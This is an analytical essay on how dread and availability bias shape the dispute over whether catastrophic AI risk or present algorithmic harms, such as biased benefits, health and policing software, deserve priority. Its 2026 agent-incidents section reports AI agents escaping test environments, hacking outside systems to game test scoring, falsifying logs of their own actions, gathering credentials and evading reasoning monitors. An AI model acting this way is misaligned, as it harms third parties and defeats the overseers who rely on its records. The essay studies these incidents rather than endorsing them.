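# How dread and availability shape disputes over which AI risks deserve priority

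## The dispute and the two psychological ideas behind it

People who build, study or regulate artificial intelligence disagree about which of its dangers deserve priority. The catastrophe-focused side prioritizes catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. The present-harms side prioritizes present-day algorithmic harm, the damage that AI systems already do through discrimination, wrongful denial of benefits, fraud or loss of privacy.

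Each side also uses an idea from the psychology of risk to explain the other's supposed mistake. Present-harms writers suspect that extinction seems so important because it is dreadful, whatever its probability. Catastrophe-focused writers suspect that biased algorithms seem so important because examples come easily to mind, whereas human extinction has no examples to recall. Psychologists developed both ideas from the 1970s on, with older hazards such as nuclear power and floods in mind.

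### A choice about one institute

A British decision illustrates the dispute over which AI risks deserve priority. In February 2025 the government changed the name of its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models, to the AI Security Institute. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias. He cited a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely.

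The announcement had already drawn criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In the same statement, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle said the government appeared to be signalling that it no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority.

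A team of testers with a fixed budget has to choose which risks to check. An engineer who spends the week checking whether a model would help someone make a pathogen cannot spend that week checking whether a benefits office's software wrongly turns people away. A second team would ease the choice, and Kyle's reply amounts to saying that one exists, though the letter gives no figures for it. The government's division between risks is also slightly inconsistent, because the institute gave up work on discrimination but kept fraud and abuse images, which also harm people now.

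The money has since grown. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, £165 million for defences against biological threats, and £10 million a year for studying how AI will reshape jobs. These sums are a poor basis for ranking the risks, because the jobs figure is annual and the institute's has no stated period. Spending on biological defence would also help against an ordinary pandemic.

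### What "priority" can mean

Much of the dispute confuses several things that a person might want more of, one of which is public attention. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who worries that talk of existential risk (the risk of extinction or something comparably final) crowds out talk of jobs and schools. Mollick also thinks that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", so his complaint is about how much of the conversation existential risk takes up.

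Research effort is another. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking papers on AI ethics. The exact shares depend on how Silva defined the categories, since each paper got a single label and work on the robustness of ordinary systems had its own category. But a change this large would probably still appear under different definitions.

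The British institute had to divide its staff time. Legislators face a different constraint. One statute can require both discrimination audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, but legislators' time and the will to enforce are limited. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the industry, accused AI executives of lobbying for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Companies' own rules give more attention to catastrophic risks. Silva points out that developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs extra safeguards, mostly cover weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. Two exceptions are the chip maker NVIDIA, whose framework includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the model developer Cohere.

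A person can therefore be on both sides without contradiction. They might want most new research money to go to catastrophic AI risk, because it is so poorly understood, and most enforcement to target discrimination, because laws against it already exist.

### How the argument reached 2026

AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety to writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2014 about artificial general intelligence, a machine able to match people across most intellectual tasks. AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society, and it expanded faster once deployed systems began causing visible harm. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru reported in 2018 that face-analysis software made more errors for some groups than for others. A year later, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm used in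 American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help.

AI ethics and AI safety both began to take formal shape in the mid-2010s, and they still work on rather different things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares their vocabularies and finds algorithmic bias and fairness on the ethics side. Most attempts to work out what happens inside a neural network belong to safety alone.

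In 2023 the disagreement became a public quarrel. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied within days that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already under way. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

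Some people then ranked the risks explicitly, and Silva quotes two of them from that year. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called replacement by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) nonetheless counts support for the 2023 moratorium as common ground between the two communities. Both may have wanted to slow companies down, but the reasons people gave are hard to reconcile with the claim of common ground.

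The latest round of the dispute began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed in a post with 37.2 million views, putting the chance above 10% within ten years. Marcus (2026) reproduced that post in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and replied that constant talk of extinction had made AI's real harms worse, partly by making the leading companies richer.

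Four days later, two left-wing American publications published opposing articles on the same day. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, urged readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. So the dispute does not simply follow party lines.

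Not everyone picks a side. *Studying People to Study AI* cites Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's classification of four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: open confrontation, disengagement, coexistence in separate compartments, and attempts to bridge the gap. Most of the quotable statements come from researchers in open confrontation.

### Dread, unknown risk and availability

People who call a fear exaggerated usually compare it with expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A hazard certain to injure 100 people this year has the same expected harm as one with a 1-in-10,000 chance of injuring a million. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) noted that defining risk this way assumes society should be indifferent between such hazards. Most people are not indifferent and, rightly or wrongly, also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it and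 whether it could kill many people at once.

The best source for the probability is often a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable cases. An insurer who wants the chance of a burglary looks up how many houses in the area had one last year. There is a base rate for wrongly refused benefits claims wherever someone keeps good records, but there is none for extinction caused by AI.

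Dread is the dimension of perceived risk that covers hazards people see as frightening, uncontrollable, fatal and catastrophic. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* observes that plane crashes frighten people more than heart disease does, although heart disease kills hundreds of thousands more, one at a time and in different places. Unknown risk is a separate dimension that covers hazards people see as new, unobservable, delayed or poorly understood. A parent may worry about a new phone mast but not a steep staircase, because anyone can see how a staircase hurts people.

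People use the availability heuristic when they judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. After two burglaries in the next street, a person may think burglary is common everywhere. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), described the heuristic as relying on the availability of "instances or scenarios", so it can also apply to an event that has never happened but is easy to picture. They called such shortcuts "usually effective", so using one is not in itself an error.

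### The same charge fits both sides

The obvious charge against those who prioritize present harms is that availability sways them, since cases with names, dates and court records come easily to mind. Years before the current dispute, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The paper compared them with people on flood plains, who tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. The nearest thing to a precedent for extinction may be the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which left perhaps a few thousand people alive and of which there is no written record.

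But scenarios count too, and films and bestsellers have made a machine takeover easy to picture. Marcus calls one such bestseller, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, entertaining science fiction with a weak account of how everyone would die. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, and that warning also applies to people who use scenarios to persuade. Many present-day harms are hard to recall because they are scattered and undramatic. Someone who loses a benefit may never learn that software made the decision. What comes to mind probably also depends a good deal on a person's job. A fairness researcher can list discriminatory systems from memory, and an engineer who tests models for deception can list deceptive models.

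Dread could distort the priorities of both sides. It could increase concern about extinction, which is about as fatal and uncontrollable as a hazard can be, but it can also make people avoid the subject. Yudkowsky suggests that the prospect of extinction is so unpleasant that people look for reasons why it will not happen. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky observes, admittedly from anecdote, that people discuss the end of humanity "with perfect calm" when a child's cancer would horrify them. If that is common, extinction in the abstract may arouse less dread than a single wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error. Unknown risk also applies to both sides' concerns, since future systems are new and poorly understood, and so is the scoring software that a bank or welfare office declines to explain.

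### Explaining a belief does not refute it

Even if dread fully explained why a researcher believes that AI could kill everyone, the belief could still be true, just as a passenger who is terrified of flying may be on a plane with a failing engine. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy, and Yudkowsky ends the 2008 chapter with a warning against it: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Yudkowsky is a party to the dispute, and the warning helps defend his own conclusions, but it is correct and helps defend the present-harms side just as well.

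It applies to motives as much as to biases. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future regards AI executives as self-interested and unfit to regulate themselves, but judges the technology separately and accepts that it is dangerous. The group wants companies to answer for past harm and the law to prevent future harm.

Psychology has a more modest use. If a person would hold a belief whether or not it were true, their holding it is not evidence for it, just as a reading from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is not evidence of the temperature. If dread alone explained Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, the figure would deserve no weight, but any argument Hubinger gave for it would still need an answer.

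This matters more for catastrophic AI risk than for harms that can be counted, such as wrongly refused claims. A sound count stays sound even if the person who compiled it is biased. Catastrophic AI risk has no base rate, so estimates of its probability rest heavily on personal judgement, and proof of a bias would remove a larger part of the evidence. This applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Marcus's assurance that nobody needs to worry about extinction within five years is also a judgement about something that has never happened.

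## The case for putting catastrophic AI risk first

People on the catastrophe-focused side disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold, but their case for giving it priority usually rests on five premises:

1. The harm could be as great as the death of everyone alive.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
3. Nobody could reverse it.
4. There is little time to prepare.
5. Too little work is going into preventing it.

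People who put catastrophic AI risk first conclude that the next researcher or the next million pounds should go to reducing it. They can accept everything critics report about biased algorithms and still hold this view, because the expected harm of even an unlikely extinction is so large. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

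### Stakes, probability and irreversibility

People who put catastrophic risk first can cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) on how severe the harm could be. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the evidence. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible, either because they expect AI never to become capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report recommends no policies, but its scope bears on the dispute over priorities. It leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems.

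The evidence on probability is thinner. In March, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. METR judged the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions (those that conflict with what its developers or users intend) to be "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this judgement because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use comes only after release, which is too late for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

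In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered more advanced models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

"Not negligible" could describe a wide range of probabilities. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction and a 1-in-a-million chance might both qualify, but the first implies 8 million expected deaths and the second 8,000. Much of the case depends on which is closer to the truth, and experts disagree widely.

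Bengio and colleagues count something as loss of control only if people could not easily regain it, so irreversibility is partly a matter of definition. It is uncertain whether any real failure would meet that definition. One that did would rule out the usual way of making technology safe, which is to learn from accidents. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. By contrast, a benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim can pay it later, even if it cannot undo an eviction that followed.

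### Time and neglect

Bengio and colleagues report that the length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. (An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer rather than only answering questions.) If AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could become faster still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this is happening at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on trust when judging how much time is left.

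This side's record of predicting dates is also a reason for caution. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had once put a 90% chance on artificial intelligence arriving between 2005 and 2025, a statement he had come to regard as "complete gibberish". But the argument depends only on a fair chance that preparation will take longer than the time available, not on an exact date. Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation, although acting too early is also risky because governments may lock in measures that do not work.

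The case for priority also assumes that too little work is done on catastrophic AI risk. Bengio and colleagues describe alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, as scientifically unsolved. Anthropic wrote in September that it was "critical that alignment and security mature faster than capabilities advance", and gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown. The claim of neglect is harder to defend as a comparison with work on present harms, because by Silva's count, safety papers at AI conferences outnumbered ethics papers by 2025. "Too little" has to mean too little for the size of the problem, so this premise depends on the estimates of stakes and probability and adds little independent support.

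### Nobody remembers an extinction

If the argument is sound, its proponents need to explain why it persuades so few people. In 2008, Yudkowsky began his explanation with availability, the tendency to judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can recall a human extinction.

Protection against small disasters can make people less ready for large ones. Yudkowsky cites research on dams and levees, which made floods rarer but seem to have given people a false sense of security. People took fewer precautions, and the floods that still occurred were so much more destructive that average yearly damage rose. An AI company that fixes every small failure could become overconfident in the same way.

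Physicists had no examples of a nuclear chain reaction either when Leo Szilard suggested that one could power a weapon. Yudkowsky recounts that Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" The story shows that a good scientist can wrongly dismiss something unprecedented, but it is a selected case, because people have also predicted many disasters that never came, and few of those predictions are famous.

Yudkowsky also thinks people misjudge risks that could come about in several ways. If seven independent disasters each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 52%, and people tend to guess lower. This is a better reason to worry about extinction in general than to believe any particular story about AI. Most detailed accounts of an AI takeover require several things to all happen, and people tend to overestimate the chance of that. If seven things must happen and each has a 90% chance, the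 chance of all seven is only about 48%.

Another part of the explanation is social. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which smoke entered a room from under a door. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they were with two others who deliberately ignored it. In the same way, each person may take everyone else's calm about AI as a sign that nothing is wrong. This explanation was stronger in 2008 than it is now, because hundreds of researchers and executives have since publicly warned of extinction.

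These arguments all extrapolate from research on floods, smoke and small bets. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experiments yet existed on the psychology of existential risk itself. An estimate made without examples to recall is unreliable, but not necessarily too low.

### Why developers might underrate their own systems

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a similar criticism of the people who build AI. In 2018, he drafted for a research agenda on AI and human survival a list of biases that could lead developers to underrate danger. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the list, worried that AI academics knew too little cognitive science, and Critch published it only years later. Many well-known psychology experiments had by then failed to replicate, so he chose effects that had held up.

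The illusion of control, an unduly high expectation of one's own success, could keep developers from noticing that a system had become too powerful for anyone to stop. Critch cites a review of 53 experiments on this bias. Even developers who did notice might wrongly think the system safe. One cause could be mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as one encounters them more, since developers spend months with a model before releasing it. Optimism bias, which makes people think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer or divorced, might convince each company that its own model is the safe one. Software teams seem especially prone to escalation of commitment, the tendency to press on with a failing plan because of what one has already invested. Critch also listed scope neglect, which could push estimates in either direction.

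Critch cites no experiments on AI developers, so the list describes how they could go wrong, not how often they do. Parts of it also fit safety researchers. They think about catastrophe every day, and many have built their careers on it. The list also leaves out money, although a developer who owns shares in the company has an obvious reason to think its products are safe.

### The agent incidents of 2026

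Until this year, researchers focused on catastrophic AI risk had to rely mostly on theory and laboratory demonstrations. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI for an investigation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how their test was automatically scored, so that they could cheat. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7%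 of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

The investigators had far more material than they could read and left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

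OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and says that current capabilities create "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". A company has reasons to play down such an incident and, if it sells powerful models, perhaps to play it up. The account does include some details that are embarrassing for OpenAI. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening.

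Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the targets as part of a simulation. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and retracted that interpretation. It now thinks the models acted recklessly and read the evidence selectively to justify carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the setting was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

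Anthropic's first explanation was too reassuring, as we would expect from Critch's list. But the company says it made this mistake because it was hurrying to disclose the incidents, which is at least as good an explanation.

Anthropic later found other cases, some of them on government websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates these as much less severe, with minimal real-world impact.

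### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence about each condition.

The evidence on capabilities has changed most. In February Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems could not cause loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. Their evidence predates December 2025, and their point about long tasks is out of date. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and OpenAI's agents divided up work among themselves for days. But the agents did not show that they could survive a determined attempt to remove them. OpenAI began stopping the test runs the same day a security alert exposed the activity.

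Evidence of a harmful tendency is mixed. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, describing it in their reasoning as unethical. Others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group. Catastrophe-focused researchers argue that an AI system can be dangerous without wanting to hurt anyone, and this is easier to believe when an agent will break into a stranger's computers for a test score. But killing people for a larger reward would be far more extreme, and nobody has observed an agent that would do it.

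The companies' own mistakes largely created the opportunity. Both ran the tests without the safeguards that customers get, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. A critic could reasonably call this ordinary negligence and ask for ordinary liability. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' view that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

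The damage the companies describe was to computer systems and data. Some of it was clearly a present-day harm, since the agents obtained private data from Hugging Face. The incidents also give more reason to expect some of the steps a catastrophe would require, especially agents getting around controls and coordinating without permission. They provide no base rate for the later steps, such as taking lasting control of a company or an army.

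They also bear on an assumption the five premises leave out, that extra work would reduce the risk. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 would prevent 800,000 expected deaths, but a programme that didn't lower the chance would prevent none. There is some evidence that work on today's models helps. In a simulated version of its worst incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the setup its customers use.

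Monitoring has improved as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the setting as a simulation. Companies can most easily test for and train away faults they have already seen, so the same effort would probably reduce the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe by less than these gains suggest.

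## The case for putting present-day harms first

Work aimed at an unprecedented catastrophe may turn out to have prevented nothing. People on the present-harms side would rather spend the money on failures that have already happened and whose causes investigators can find. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems are already harming people, and courts, auditors and researchers have documented it.
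2. Most of the harm falls on people with little power to avoid it or fight it.
3. Engineers and lawmakers know how to prevent much of it.
4. It is possible to name who is responsible.
5. Fixing today's systems teaches people what later systems will need.

Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major made several of these points in 2023, after the letter calling for a pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper on language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they called the harms "real and present" and blamed the people and companies that deploy automated systems. They dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

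Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". This is partly a moral claim that a harm matters more when its victims cannot easily sue or go elsewhere. That claim alone does not favour present harms, because extinction would kill the powerless too. But everyone has a selfish reason to prevent extinction, while wealthier people mostly escape a faulty benefits system, so there is less political pressure to fix it.

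### Three documented cases

The Dutch childcare-benefits affair is probably the best-known case. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, with Dutch citizenship as one of the factors. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Over the whole affair, they wrongly accused roughly 26,000 parents and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory use of nationality data.

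The 26,000 figure covers the whole affair, not just the algorithm's part in it. Officials began wrongly accusing parents years before they had the model, and much of the damage came from their rule of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Better software would have spared some families, though probably fewer than a more lenient rule would have.

In the American health-care case, the fault was in the algorithm itself. Hospitals wanted to find patients who most needed extra help, but the algorithm predicted which patients would cost the most. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm scored Black patients too low. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated in 2019 that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on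 a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

The hospital algorithm is also the best example of a present-day failure with a lesson for later systems. It did what its designers specified, but they had specified the wrong thing. Researchers who worry about advanced AI fear a more dangerous version of the same mistake. The lesson is incomplete, though, because an advanced system might hide what it was doing from the people checking it, which the hospital algorithm could not do.

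A more recent case concerns the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the National Physical Laboratory had tested the software and found that, at a lower setting, its false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. These rates don't measure how many people were harmed, since an officer is supposed to check each match before acting on it.

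Police chiefs already had a partial remedy, which was to require a closer resemblance before the software reported a match. They adopted it, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. More research money would not have helped much, because the police knew about the remedy and decided it lost them too many leads. The case is a better argument for giving present harms priority in enforcement than in research.

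It can be hard to say who is responsible for a harm. When a car's brakes fail, investigators can usually trace the crash to the manufacturer, but researchers still disagree about which social problems social media causes. The list of known cases is also skewed, because the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, relies on what journalists choose to report.

All of these cases are far smaller in scale than extinction. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction implies about 300 expected deaths for every parent in the Dutch affair. So people who put present harms first need to show that those harms are real and also give a reason to doubt the probability of catastrophe, or to doubt that anyone can usefully put a number on it.

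### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer both reasons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. A new method has to become a product, and then people and organisations have to learn to use it. The gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because owners had to redesign their factories first.

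Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help find undiagnosed patients. Its failure is a reason for caution about relying on developers' own safety tests for any kind of AI.

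Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is actually zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement could settle in advance whether it will happen. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, entrenched discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance are far more important.

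They also reject calculations of expected harm for AI catastrophe because there is neither a base rate nor a precise model from which to estimate its probability. They prefer policies that would help no matter who turns out to be right, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection.

This is a reasonable way to choose some policies, but it does not settle the priority dispute. Although the risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative, astronomers observed it more closely instead of ignoring it. A government that funds benefits audits instead of research on loss of control is also assuming something about the probability of catastrophe, even if nobody has estimated it explicitly.

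In a September 2025 guide for readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. The Hugging Face break-in fits this thesis poorly, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that an organisation would immediately shut down a system that broke laws to complete a task. OpenAI did stop the runs, but not until weeks after one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages.

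Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, assessed a similar argument, that humanity will have several opportunities to prevent an existential threat. They concluded that neither this argument nor the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from current harms was a compelling reason to give existential risk lower priority. Several opportunities are reassuring only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

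In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) said it would hold unless there was a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. This concession matters because several companies are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement.

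By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were planning regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Kapoor and his colleagues agree that agents have improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who call AI a "normal" technology, also worry about misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI could help hackers and bioterrorists, who do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. But they think restricting access to models would gain a few months at most, so they would rather spend money on defending hospitals and power grids and on screening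 orders for synthetic biology.

### Where Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the ethics critics

AI ethics critics often share Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence, but many have a lower opinion of the technology. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) says that AI still does not work as advertised and that people who predict doom vastly exaggerate its capabilities. Watters also dislikes the word "normal" because it makes the spread of AI sound like inevitable progress rather than a choice by powerful people.

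Narayanan and Kapoor deny being AI sceptics. In 2025 they renamed their newsletter, previously called AI Snake Oil, because they wanted to write less about AI's present-day effects and more about the medium term. Kapoor and colleagues now criticise people who treat preserving existing institutions as a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A critic like Watters might want a benefits office to stop using its scoring software, while Narayanan and Kapoor would probably ask how the office could use it safely.

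Their work supports only part of the case for putting present harms first, because much of what worries them, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, is still mostly in the future. Someone could agree with all of it and still think that inequality over the next decade deserves priority over this year's wrongful refusals.

### Science fiction and fear

Supporters of the present-harms argument also have to explain why extinction gets so much attention, and one explanation they give is that people already know the story. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *No need to wait for the future*, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter cited, complained that important but non-existential risks did not get the same "Hollywood-level attention", a remark that PC Gamer repeated in *That Musk-signed open letter calling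 for a pause on AI development*. A film about extinction is easier to imagine than one about a hospital algorithm that predicts cost instead of illness.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a historical version of the charge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace current debates to the 1990s, when Vernor Vinge wrote essays and novels about a coming "Singularity", in which machines would rapidly become superintelligent and humanity would either die out or become godlike. Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that this dream still shapes debate.

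Another explanation is dread, which the critics suspect stops people from asking how likely extinction is. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, thinks the vocabulary contributes, because talk of autonomous, superintelligent entities directs public concern and lawmaking at the wrong things.

The history may well be right, but it is weak evidence on whether the danger is real. Szilard had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells before suggesting that a real one was possible, but writers have also imagined many machines that nobody built. Fiction might explain why people picture a rogue machine more readily than a person misusing AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) criticized that emphasis, arguing that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do the same harm much sooner.

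### Who gains from talk of extinction

Critics also think the apocalyptic story is good for business. Gebru told Democracy Now! that technology executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules intended to restrain it. Duran (2026) asked in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* whether the story was a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, treats artificial general intelligence in *Artificial Power* (2025) as a myth that helps the industry dismiss other concerns.

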